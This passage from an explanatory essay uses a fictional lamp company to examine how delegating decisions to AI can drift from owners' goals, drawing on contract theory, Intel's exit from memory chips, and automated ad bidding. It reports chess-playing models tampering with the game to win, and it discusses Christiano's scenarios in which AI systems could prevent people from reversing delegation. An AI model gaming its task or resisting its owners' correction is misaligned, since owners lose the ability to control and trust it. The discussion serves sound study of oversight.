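A complicated plan can also take a decision away from the person at the top even when everyone involved is loyal. On 1 August 1914, a telegram from his ambassador in London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to believe that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany didn't attack France. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the army went west as planned.

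The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so the Kaiser's order might have made no difference. But after the war, the general who had run the army's railway section published a book arguing that he could have turned the trains round. The Kaiser had formal authority over the objective that evening, but he could not check whether his chief of staff was right.

### What an objective leaves out

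The sisters can state their objective in one sentence, but the company will face situations that the sentence doesn't cover. Twenty events that may or may not happen, such as a strike, a new tariff or a fire, can combine in more than a million ways, so the sisters can't write an instruction for each combination.

Suppose the county offers Corrie a large grant to move four miles to the next town, close enough for all the workers to commute. The move would violate the sisters' sentence but might be consistent with their reasons for it. Or suppose a battery has a fault that will probably hurt nobody, and a recall would cost £300,000. The objective doesn't mention safety, so whoever deals with the fault has to make a value judgement, in the course of ordinary work, about how much a small risk to strangers matters.

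Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that may happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters largely because the owner may decide whatever the contract leaves open. The sisters have this right, but they can use it only if they learn that something the contract doesn't cover has come up. A factory manager who received the county's offer would probably telephone them. An AI might compare the offer with the objective, reject it in a second and record it as routine correspondence.

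The AI has to fill such gaps, and much of what it uses comes from its training, as Llama's ranking of shareholders, employees and customers did.

### Measured and unmeasured work

An owner who worries about gaps might give the AI more numerical targets. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this can make things worse. It begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what the tests covered.

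In a central version of their model, a worker divides his attention between a task the owner can measure and one she can't. He finds both equally taxing and is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Within that amount, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he does what the owner asks. If she adds a bonus for the measured task, he earns more by working on it, so he moves all his attention there. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

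Suppose a salesman at Corrie will work 10 hours without a bonus. He can spend them selling lamps, which the sisters can measure, or keeping commuters' trust, which they can't. If the value of his work is the square root of the product of the hours he spends on each task, an even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. With a bonus on sales, he works 14 hours and spends them all selling. His selling hours nearly triple, but the value of his work falls to √(14 × 0) = 0.

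The result depends on trust being essential. If every hour were worth one unit whichever task he chose, the bonus would raise the total value from 10 to 14, and the sisters might be right to pay it. So the model is a case against strong incentives on part of a job whose other parts are important and hard to measure, but not against numerical targets in general.

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why pay inside companies depends so little on measured results. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. With a large sales bonus, a salaried manager could gain from sales while running down the company's restaurant, whereas a franchisee who did so would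 harm his own investment.

Competition has therefore not pushed every company towards the strongest measurable incentives. Customers' trust eventually affects profit, so a company that wrecks it tends to suffer. But the jobs in the sisters' town may never affect profit, in which case the market gives Corrie no reason to protect them.

An AI earns no wage and doesn't get tired, but its computing power is limited, and a training score or numerical target can direct its effort as a bonus directs a salesman's. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is an intent-aligned AI with no single figure to maximise. Even then, its users may have to describe what they want through measurable stand-ins, as advertisers do when they pay per purchase because they can't observe loyalty.

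Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies. An employer can give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and pay a bonus only to the first. Corrie could set a sales target for one AI and leave product safety to a second that has no target. An employer can also use constraints instead of incentives. The sisters could forbid the AI to move jobs out of the town, which is easier than deciding how much to reward it for each job it keeps.

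### Goals that improve by trial and error

Holmstrom and Milgrom's salesman neglects trust because nobody pays him for it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects society to neglect hard-to-measure goals in a similar way, because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. If Alice wants Bob to vote for her, she can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good.

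Christiano lists other pairs of goals that look alike but differ in this respect. Police can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper without increasing her control over resources. At first, people would notice these gaps, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. As the systems grew more complicated, the repairs would become too difficult for people to work out by reasoning and would need trial and error, which would again aim at something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together work against any large attempt at repair.

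In this account, people don't decide to hand over their goals. Companies with measurable goals improve faster than those without, and goals that are harder to measure lose influence even if people still hold them. The town can count its jobs, for instance, so the sisters' condition is easier to protect than their wish for those jobs to be "decent". The argument is about society as a whole, though, and doesn't show that a particular owner must give up a goal.

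In replies to readers, Christiano said he was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the period between people losing the ability to steer and something dramatic happening could be quite short.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the intermediate stage was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align AI better and to reverse harms such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would lose nearly all control. A different reader expected AI to improve human reasoning as well, which would make it easier to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Another thought Christiano was describing the present, since institutions were chasing numbers long before machine learning.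 That last comment supports the mechanism but weakens the case that AI causes it.

### Asking, guessing and reporting back

A short instruction can be enough, because a capable AI doesn't have to treat it as a complete list of what the owner cares about. It can infer that the sisters want jobs for the people of the town and would at least like to hear about the grant. It can call them before deciding and tell them afterwards what it assumed.

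Experiments from 2025 show that AI agents don't always respect the unstated limits of an instruction. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several models to win against a strong chess program. The researchers didn't specify that the models had to win by playing chess, which most people would have taken for granted. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game without any hint that they should, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

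Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents software tasks with important details missing. The agents had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. When they did ask the user questions, they got useful information and did significantly better work. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the two experiments, and neither task resembles running a company. Still, the second result suggests that recognising when to ask can be harder for an AI than using the answer.

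Having the AI ask needn't slow a company much. Suppose 50 of Corrie's 10,000 daily decisions affect something the sisters care about, and the AI flags 40 of them. At five minutes each, the sisters can deal with those in a little over three hours. The AI fails to flag the other ten, which come to 3,650 a year. If the sisters also check 100 unflagged decisions a day at random, they will find a missed one about every ten days. They can then estimate roughly how often the AI fails to ask, but they won't catch most of its failures.

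Reports help an owner only if the owner can understand them. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains. An AI could honestly report a change in how Corrie finances its stock, and the sisters might not recognise the change as a threat to the factory.

Owners also need to be able to act on what they learn. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegation on the scale of 100 billion AI "employees" would eventually be impossible to roll back. People would have no other way to get the work done, the AI systems could stop them, and almost all the "people" doing anything wouldn't want the change. Slow goal-setting does little harm when work continues under the old goal in the meantime, but in such a world that work could also continue after the owners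 had changed their minds. For the sisters, the length of their meetings may matter less than whether Corrie could still run for a month without the system.

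## How everyday decisions add up to a strategy nobody chose

An owner can attend every meeting and still lose her say over a company's direction if nobody asks her about it. Corrie's AI might move a few hours of assembly-line time from one lamp to another each week. No single move would be important enough to call the sisters about, yet after two years Corrie could have changed both the lamps it makes and the customers it sells to. Management researchers described how this happens among human employees decades before AI could run an assembly line.

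### Patterns that nobody planned

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, whereas most people think of it as a plan that leaders make in advance. His definition let him look for a company's strategy in its behaviour, whether or not anyone had planned it. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real strategies between two extremes. A perfectly deliberate strategy requires leaders with a precise intention, an organisation that shares it and no outside interference. A perfectly *emergent strategy* is a consistent pattern of action that nobody intended.

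Christensen and Donovan (2008) think companies rarely carry out an intended strategy without significant changes. They think emergent strategy comes from the everyday choices about priorities that middle managers, engineers, salespeople and finance staff make. These employees usually see the choices as tactical at the time.

One of Mintzberg's examples is the National Film Board of Canada, a public studio known for short documentaries. It funded a film that ran unexpectedly long, had to distribute it through cinemas, and so learned how to market long films. Other film-makers noticed and made their own, and eventually the board had a feature-film strategy without having planned one.

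Most real strategies mix intention and accident. In what Mintzberg and Waters call an *umbrella strategy*, leaders set broad aims and limits and let others decide how to act within them. In a *process strategy*, leaders control things like staffing and structure and leave the content of the strategy to others. If the sisters gave their AI only an objective, they would have an umbrella strategy. They would have deliberately let a pattern emerge, although they might still dislike it.

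### How a project reaches the top

Joseph Bower's *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970) followed investment projects through a large company. Bower found that projects mostly started lower in the company and moved up, although formally top managers chose a strategy and then paid for projects that fit it. A plant manager who is short of capacity defines a project to solve the problem. A middle manager then decides whether to back it. His reputation depends on how his projects turn out, so he favours those that look good on the company's own measures. Top managers approve most of what reaches them, because a project gets that far only if somebody they trust has already argued for it.

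Top managers still influence strategy, but much of their influence is indirect. They decide how to divide the company into units, what to measure and what to reward. These choices affect which projects a middle manager dares to back, months before anyone asks for approval.

In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Bower and Clark Gilbert described a corporate controller who received a request to pay for a large chimney. Curious, he flew out to the division and found that the managers had already built and equipped a whole factory. They had bought it in pieces small enough not to need head office's approval, and the chimney was the one piece they couldn't divide.

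If AI ran Corrie, it would define the projects and choose which to back. The sisters would approve the chimneys. Their best chance to influence the other decisions would be in choosing the measures they gave the AI at the start.

### How Intel left the memory business

Robert Burgelman, a professor at Stanford's business school, extended Bower's account and then applied it to the chipmaker Intel. His *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991) treats a company as an ecology in which projects compete for resources. Projects that fit the official strategy follow what he calls the induced process, while those that start outside it follow the autonomous process.

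Intel's founders set out in 1968 to replace the magnetic memory in computers with chips. Their most important product was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. The microprocessor was not part of this plan. Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, wanted a set of chips that seemed to require about a dozen designs. Intel engineer Ted Hoff reduced the number to four, one of which was a small computer on a chip. In an interview on Metacast, Burgelman recounted that Intel sold Busicom the rights to the microprocessor for $60,000 and later got them back by offering cheaper chips.

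Japanese companies then learned to make equivalent memory chips and were better at large-scale manufacturing, and memory became a commodity with thin margins. Microprocessors still sold to small, specialised markets, but they earned more. When its factories were full, Intel gave extra capacity to the products with the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. For example, if the margin were £400 on a wafer of memory chips and £2,000 on a wafer of microprocessors, the next free wafer would go to microprocessors. According to the Innovation Zen blog article *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), production managers met every month to divide the capacity, using figures from the sales and finance departments.

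Month by month, Intel's production planners gave memory chips less factory capacity, following a rule about margins. Top managers still described Intel as a memory company, and research spending followed that official strategy. Intel kept spending as much on memory (DRAM) research as on microprocessor research while its factories shifted to other chips.

Intel had moved far from DRAM, a type of memory chip, before its leaders decided what to do about it. According to Burgelman (2005), in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, top managers were weighing an exit at the end of 1984, when DRAM had been a minor part of Intel's products for five years. On a graph that Andrew Grove, Intel's chief executive from 1987, showed at a 1989 conference, revenue from microprocessors and other logic chips overtook memory revenue in 1981 or 1982. The memory total probably included other memory chips that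 kept selling after DRAM had faded, which would explain why this date is later than Burgelman's. Burgelman put Intel's remaining share of the DRAM market at 3% to 4%. A teaching case on the company has the share falling from 83% to 1.3% over ten years, and the 1.3% may describe a later year.

The earliest hints that Intel should leave the memory business came from managers returning from Japan, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996). In his book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, Grove recalled asking Gordon Moore, then the chief executive, in mid-1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. Intel announced its exit from DRAM that year. By then, only one of its eight chip factories was still making memory. Grove remembered a customer saying that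 Intel had taken a long time to decide.

### A tenth at a time

Corrie could abandon its commuters in the same way. Suppose the cheap supermarket lamp earns more per hour on the assembly line than the older, sturdy commuter lamp, and each quarter the AI moves a tenth of the older lamp's remaining capacity to the cheap one. After *n* quarters, the older lamp has 0.9^*n* of its original capacity.

| Quarter | Moved in that quarter, as a share of the original capacity | Left for the older lamp |
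|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 7% | 66% |
| 7 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |

After ten quarters 35% is left, though nobody decided to withdraw from the commuter market. Each move is also smaller than the last, so anyone who watches single decisions has less reason to worry each quarter.

The sisters could require the AI to ask before moving more than 15% of a product's capacity at once, but none of its moves would be that large. A limit on the total change would work much better. If the AI had to ask before cutting any product below 70% of the capacity it had when the sisters last agreed on the product range, the AI would have to stop and ask in the fourth quarter. This limit would take almost no effort to apply, but it would protect only what the sisters thought to count.

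In this example Corrie still earns its £2 million and the factory stays in the town, so the AI has met its objective. But the cheap lamp snaps together from bought parts, so Corrie can hire less skilled people and pay them less. The sisters wanted the town to have decent jobs, but the condition they wrote down was about where the factory is, and the drift towards supermarkets did not break it.

### Suppliers, code and new staff

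Intel's managers could have explained why they moved capacity. A company's AI agents may also prefer some options for reasons unrelated to its margins, and those preferences add up over many decisions.

Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of similar items, such as products for sale, with one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the AI-described item more often than human judges did. A purchasing agent with this bias would slowly fill Corrie's list of suppliers with firms that let AI write their sales material. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

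Models show a similar bias when choosing programming languages. Twist and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, asked models to start software projects for which Python was a poor choice, and the models still picked it 58% of the time. A company that let agents start all its projects could end up with most of its software in one language, and then need staff and tools to match. An agent that picks each experiment by how quickly the last one produced useful results could also narrow a research programme.

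In one small trial, a whole line of business started this way. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to make a profit, and it chose the suppliers, stock and prices, but the shop lost money. An employee asked, half as a joke, for a tungsten cube. Other people ordered cubes too, and the AI began stocking what it called speciality metal items, often selling them for less than it had paid.

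Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, and none of the experiments followed a company for years as Burgelman followed Intel. Competition should also correct part of the problem, because a company that buys from bad suppliers or sells metal below cost will notice the loss or close. But competition gives a company no reason to correct a bias between equally good suppliers or applicants, even if the owner would have cared which one the company chose. When many companies use the same model, they share its bias. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that errors may stop being isolated when essential institutions share models and decision systems.

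### While the way back is open

A pattern that an owner dislikes does limited damage if she can undo it. For quite a while, Intel could have gone back to making memory chips. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation study of Burgelman's theory, quotes his observation that Intel's factories could at first be "fairly easily converted" from DRAM to other chips. They could probably have been converted back. Intel also still had its DRAM researchers, who led the company in making circuits smaller. Paying them was a waste by the standards of the margin rule, but it kept a return to memory possible and preserved a skill that microprocessors also needed.

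An AI that divided Corrie's whole budget strictly by margin might cut the research along with the production. It would stop paying for the older lamp's mould and spare supplier, and stop training people to seal it.

Suppose that restoring the commuter lamp's capacity would cost £20,000 at the start, and that the cost grows by 30% each quarter as bicycle shops sign with a rival and the engineer who understood the seal retires. Suppose also that restoring it is worth £150,000 to the sisters, who review the product range once a year. After the first year, restoring it would cost about £57,000, but the lamp still has two-thirds of its capacity and nothing looks urgent. After the second year, it would cost about £163,000, so the sisters would rather keep the supermarket lamp. They still have the right to decide, and they may understand the choice perfectly well, but by the second review going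 back costs more than it is worth to them.

The AI's figures can make the drift look wiser than it was. The simulation study describes a loop in which a product that gets resources gains skill and scale and becomes more profitable, so it qualifies for more resources. At Corrie, the commuter lamp would lose volume, so each one would cost more to make and its margin would fall further. By the tenth quarter the gap in margins could be large even if it began as a small accident, and an auditor checking the latest figures would agree with the AI.

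Keeping the option to reverse earlier decisions therefore costs money every year. If Corrie spent £30,000 a year on the mould, the second supplier and the trained engineer, that would be 1.5% of its profit target, and a rival with no attachment to its products would save the money. A fixed cost matters less as a company grows, but this one would rise with growth if every new activity needed its own reserve of people who could do the work without AI.

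Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments could become unable to take back the work they delegate to AI. In his account, AI systems direct public money and staff to whichever crisis is most visible. Experts in long-term problems leave or get reassigned, and officials then delegate more because fewer people are left who can do the work. Below some level of human capacity, rebuilding it costs more than an institution will pay while it competes with cheaper AI. In his simulations, governments reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if they keep registers for challenging AI decisions and reserve a minimum share of attention for important problems.

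Those years come from equations, not from observing any government, so they show only that a loop of this kind can end badly. Sahoo's remedies are more useful than his dates. He proposes protected budgets for prevention and a class of decisions that people must deliberate on themselves, even when that is slower, because the ability to deliberate fades without practice. Intel's DRAM laboratory worked a little like a protected budget, although nobody intended it to.

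### A rule that served its owners

Intel's story can also support the opposite conclusion. People wrote the margin rule to make Intel money, and when it diverged from the official strategy, the rule served that goal better. By 1992 Intel was the largest semiconductor manufacturer in the world. Its leaders had lost control of the strategy for several years, but the company still pursued their objective. If strategy can emerge from lower-level decisions and still serve the goal people set, handing strategy to AI need not mean handing over the goal.

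Burgelman drew a similar lesson from IBM in a 1993 talk, reported in Stanford University News Service's *Balancing tradition with innovation main task for managers*. He criticised the company for following its official plan and pushing mainframe computers while rivals sold newer desktop systems. "They lined up the troops and marched them off a cliff," he said. He thought a company could let new projects compete inside it, but he said that "internal selection must reflect external selection pressures". On this view, competition rewards companies whose leaders don't hold rigidly to a set strategy.

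This is good evidence that leaders can delegate strategy and keep an objective such as profit. But it comes from a company that survived, and the simulation study cites Burgelman's own suggestion that Intel might just have been lucky. It also applies much less to objectives other than profit. Burgelman's condition requires a company to choose its projects as the market would, which means ignoring whether the jobs in the sisters' town are decent. An owner who wants something customers don't pay for has to put it into the allocation rule, for example by counting each skilled job as worth £5,000 a year, and accept the lower profit.

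Even as a way to maximize profit, the rule worked only while current margins were a fair guide to future ones. The concern with margins that had led Intel to leave a dying business later helped keep it out of the growing business of phone chips, when it turned down the chance to make them for the iPhone. Burgelman told Metacast that Intel's finance team had reportedly made errors in estimating the return, though he had not seen the calculations himself. He thought Intel also feared that cheap phone chips would lower its average margin and its share price.

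Intel's people could at least see the short rule they were following, which was to allocate capacity by margin per wafer. Grove could have changed it at any monthly meeting if he had wanted to stay in the memory business. An AI that allocates capacity by its own forecast of future profit may do better than any such rule, but its owners couldn't read the forecast the same way. They could still set the objective and check the totals, but they would find it much harder to tell which of their wishes the forecast had left out.

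A company can also change its objective after the fact. Once Intel had become a microprocessor company, Grove made microprocessors its official strategy and, in his word, "vectorized" everyone in that direction. He had good reasons and other options, so the choice was his. If the sisters announce after ten quarters that Corrie has always been a supermarket supplier, they may have equally good reasons, but by then they may have no other business left to choose.

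## Advertising bought with only a goal and a budget

Companies that advertise on Facebook, Instagram or Google increasingly choose only a goal and a budget, and let the platform's software decide who sees the advertisement, where it appears and how much to pay for each showing. The software divides their money according to predictions they can't read, whereas Intel's managers could read the rule that moved their factory capacity from one chip to another. Businesses already spend tens of billions of dollars a year this way, so there is evidence of what happens when people keep the goal and a machine does most of the rest.

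### What the advertiser enters

Suppose the sisters want to sell Corrie's commuter lamp through Instagram. They use Advantage+, the automated advertising service of Instagram's owner, Meta. They pick an objective, such as sales, app installs or enquiries from possible customers, and connect a list of products with prices and pictures. They set a budget and may add a target cost per sale. They can also set a few firm limits, such as the country and a minimum age. But if they ask for people who like cycling, Meta's system treats this as a suggestion and shows the ad to other people when it predicts better results from them.

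The sisters would have to opt out to avoid this automation. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Susan Li told investors that advertisers running sales, app or lead campaigns now have it "turned on from the beginning".

Google's Performance Max, which opened to all advertisers in 2021, takes much the same inputs. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a product list, pictures and text, and perhaps a target cost per sale or a target return. Google's system uses these to assemble advertisements and places them across its search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites.

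### How much of Meta's plan exists

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta wanted to fully automate advertising by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, which summarised the report, an advertiser would submit only a budget and either a product image or a web address. TheCable's *Meta to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026* adds that Meta was working on advertisements that change in real time based on details such as the viewer's location.

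Meta then took several steps in that direction. It began merging its targeting options on 23 June 2025, as PPC Land's *Meta announces generative AI advances for advertisers at Cannes Lions* (2025) reported. By May 2026 it had closed two older kinds of Advantage+ campaign and moved advertisers to a single structure, according to its developer notes, *Version 25.0* (2026). It also opened an AI assistant to all advertisers. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* reports that the assistant had helped small businesses cut their cost per result by 12%.

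In June 2026 Meta extended automation to the advertisement itself by introducing an "end-to-end creative" tool, which *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race* (EMARKETER, 2026) describes as a quick way to create, test and launch campaigns in a brand's existing style. According to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026), advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. In July, 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements, but a business that uses one only to brighten a photograph still makes most of the advertisement itself. Bidding, audience selection and placement had become automatic by default for the main kinds of campaign. Advertisers could also generate a complete advertisement from one picture, but there is little evidence that this was normal.

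The spending figures also suggest that the change is incomplete. In the autumn of 2025, Meta's fully automated tools had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $60 billion, about 30% of its advertising revenue at the time. By July 2026 the run rate was over $75 billion, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Advertising revenue in the second quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so the automated share was about 32%. The share had barely risen in nine months, though the figures are rounded and leave out campaigns that automate only some of the decisions.

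### One multiplier for every bid

Whenever somebody opens Instagram, the platform holds auctions for the advertising space. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, set out the problem that bidding software solves. Let *v*ⱼ be the estimated value of winning auction *j*, such as the sales it should bring, and let *p*ⱼ be its price. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the software buys that space and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget *B* and a minimum return *τ*, the software tries to

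maximise Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

subject to Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *B* and Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ *τ* Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

The first limit keeps spending within the budget. The second requires the purchases as a whole to bring at least *τ* pounds of value for each pound spent. A target cost per sale is a version of the second limit in which every sale is assigned the same value.

The best way to do this is to rank the spaces by value per pound and buy from the top until reaching a limit. Suppose the last space worth buying brings *r* pounds of value per pound. The software should then buy every space where *v*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ is at least *r*, which means every space priced at *v*ⱼ/*r* or less. If the winner of an auction pays only what was needed to beat the next bidder, the software can win exactly these spaces by multiplying every estimate of value by the same number, 1/*r*, and bidding the result.

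Aggarwal and colleagues derive the multiplier from the two limits. Rewritten for a minimum return, their formula is

*m* = (1 + *α*ₜ)/(*τα*ₜ + *α*ᵦ).

Here *α*ᵦ measures how much more value the advertiser would get if the budget were slightly larger, and *α*ₜ measures the gain from slightly loosening the limit on returns. A limit that doesn't constrain bidding has an *α* of zero. If only the budget constrains bidding, the multiplier is 1/*α*ᵦ.

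Suppose Corrie can buy four advertising spaces, and half the price of each lamp is left after the cost of making it.

| Space | Price | Estimated sales | Return if Corrie buys every space down to this one | Profit from this space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £200 | £1,000 | 5.0 | £300 |
| B | £400 | £1,200 | 3.7 | £200 |
| C | £450 | £900 | 3.0 | £0 |
| D | £600 | £600 | 2.2 | −£300 |

With a multiplier of 0.4, Corrie bids £400 for A and £480 for B and wins both, but its bids for C and D are too low. At 0.6 it also wins C, and at 1.1 it wins all four.

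If the sisters set a budget of £2,000 and a minimum return of 2.2, the software buys every space. It spends £1,650 and brings in £3,700 of sales, which meets both limits. But space D brings in only £600 of sales for £600, and the sisters lose £300 on it after the cost of making the lamps. They earn £200 in total, but would have earned £500 if the software had stopped after B. The minimum return applies to the average across all purchases, so high returns at the top of the list offset low ones further down.

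A budget of £600 or a minimum return of 3.6 would have stopped the software after B, but the sisters would have had to know the prices to choose those numbers. Software can also maximise value minus cost, which suits a profit-seeking owner better. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this requires advertisers to express values in money, which can be difficult for them.

The sisters' two numbers determine how far down the list the software buys, but the order of the list depends on the estimates *v*ⱼ, which come from prediction models, usually the platform's own. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that the true value is unknown at the time of the auction and may emerge only later, for example when somebody who saw a lamp on Monday buys it on Friday.

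The software doesn't know future prices either, so it adjusts the multiplier as it goes, bidding less when spending runs ahead of the budget and more when spending lags. If the bidder maximises value minus cost and the auctions stay similar over time, its total shortfall against perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. A campaign that enters 100 times as many auctions so falls short by about a tenth as much per auction. A single multiplier is no longer the best rule in auctions where winners pay their full bid, as they have on Google's ad exchange since 2019.

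### Sales that would have happened anyway

Suppose Corrie starts selling lamps in the United States, spends $2,000 on a campaign and gets a report of 100 sales, or $20 of advertising per sale. If 60 of those customers would have bought a lamp anyway, the campaign added only 40 sales, and each cost $50. If each lamp earns $30 after production costs, the sisters appear from the report to have gained $1,000, but they have lost $800.

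The error also changes where the money goes. Suppose half of the $2,000 was spent on people who had already put a lamp in their online basket, and half on commuters who had never heard of Corrie. The first group produced 70 reported sales, and the campaign caused 15 of them. The second produced 30, and the campaign caused 25. Each reported sale cost $14 in the first group and $33 in the second, but each sale the campaign caused cost $67 in the first and $40 in the second. Software that maximises reported sales would move money to the first group. If it moved all the money and the rates stayed the same, reported sales would rise from 100 to 140, while sales caused by the campaign would fall from 40 to 30.

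This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which a salesman neglects what his bonus doesn't measure. It can happen even when software does what it was asked to do, and here the software did find the sales the sisters asked for.

In 2015, Thomas Blake and other economists working with eBay published experiments on the company's search advertising that tested how large the gap can be. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. For other search terms, the researchers switched off advertising in some parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The advertisements attracted new and occasional customers, but most of the money was spent on regular customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative.

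These results come from one very famous company and predate today's automated campaigns. A small lamp maker that nobody searches for by name would probably gain more from advertising.

The most direct way to measure added sales is to withhold an advertisement from people chosen at random. Corrie could show its campaign to 100,000 people and withhold it from another 100,000. If 100 people in the first group and 60 in the second buy a lamp, the estimated effect is 40 added sales. But such counts vary by chance, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 15 to 65. Each added sale would then cost between about $30 and $130, a range too wide to show whether the campaign pays. A large retailer can run the same test with millions of people and get a useful answer.

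Statistical adjustments are a poor substitute for random tests. Brett Gordon and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, compared the two in 2019 using 15 advertising experiments on the platform. Even with detailed user data, the adjustments often failed to match the experiments' results.

Meta now lets advertisers aim its system at added sales, which a model predicts would not have happened without the advertising. Meta claims in *2026* (2026), a review of its use of AI, that the latest version produced 24% more added sales and other results than its standard way of crediting advertisements. If Meta's own figure is right, most advertisers, who use the standard method, are missing a good deal of what they want. Meta put the option's revenue at several billion dollars a year, a small part of the $196 billion it earned from advertising in 2025. Agencies may have little reason to switch,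 since they would have to show clients fewer sales for the same money.

### Different people see different advertisements

Some goals concern who sees an advertisement, not how many sales it brings. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in 2019 on an advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was meant to reach men and women equally. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely to click. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, so showing them advertisements costs more, and software that looks for the cheapest viewers shows an advertisement to more men.

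Another group, led by Muhammad Ali, bought job advertisements on Facebook in 2019 with identical audience settings. The audience for lumber industry jobs was 90% male in the most extreme case, and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. An employer who wanted applicants of both sexes could have got the same result without choosing any setting that caused it, and might never have noticed. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements. It agreed to build a system that brings the audience for each of these advertisements closer to the mix of people eligible to see it, a goal the government enforced because individual advertisers had no way to.

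Selective delivery also misleads advertisers who want to learn from their campaigns. Suppose Corrie compares an advertisement about safety with one about price, and 3% of parents and 1% of students buy whichever one they see. If the system shows the safety advertisement mostly to parents (80%) and the price one mostly to students (80%), 2.6% of the people who see the first will buy, compared with 1.4% for the second. The sisters would conclude that safety sells nearly twice as well, although both advertisements work equally well within each group. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call this divergent delivery, and it affects the ordinary comparison tests that platforms offer. If the sisters redesigned the lamp because of that result, the way the system delivered the advertisements would have changed Corrie's strategy.

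### The controls that came back

Advertisers complained that Performance Max was opaque and that it spent money on searches for their own brands, a kind of advertising eBay had found almost useless for itself. Google responded to these complaints in stages.

- In 2023 it let advertisers exclude brand names, including their own.
- In 2025 it let them block chosen search terms for a whole campaign.
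- Also in 2025 it added a report that splits results between search, YouTube and its other channels. The report arrived without a way to set a separate budget for each channel.

An owner can use the exclusions to correct the objective by removing sales she knows she'd get anyway. The report helps her see what the system is doing, but she still can't change most of it.

Meta has mostly promised that its software will respect brands. Li told investors in July 2026 that the new creative tool preserves a brand's identity and tone, and that Meta is building it to fit into agencies' existing work. Advertisers can also run the random tests described above. Meta's evidence on results is less useful to an individual advertiser. At the Cannes festival in June, Meta claimed that advertisers get back $4.13 for each dollar they spend, but PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) points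 out that this is an average over more than a million campaigns, some of which returned far more or far less.

### Rivalry and the platform's design

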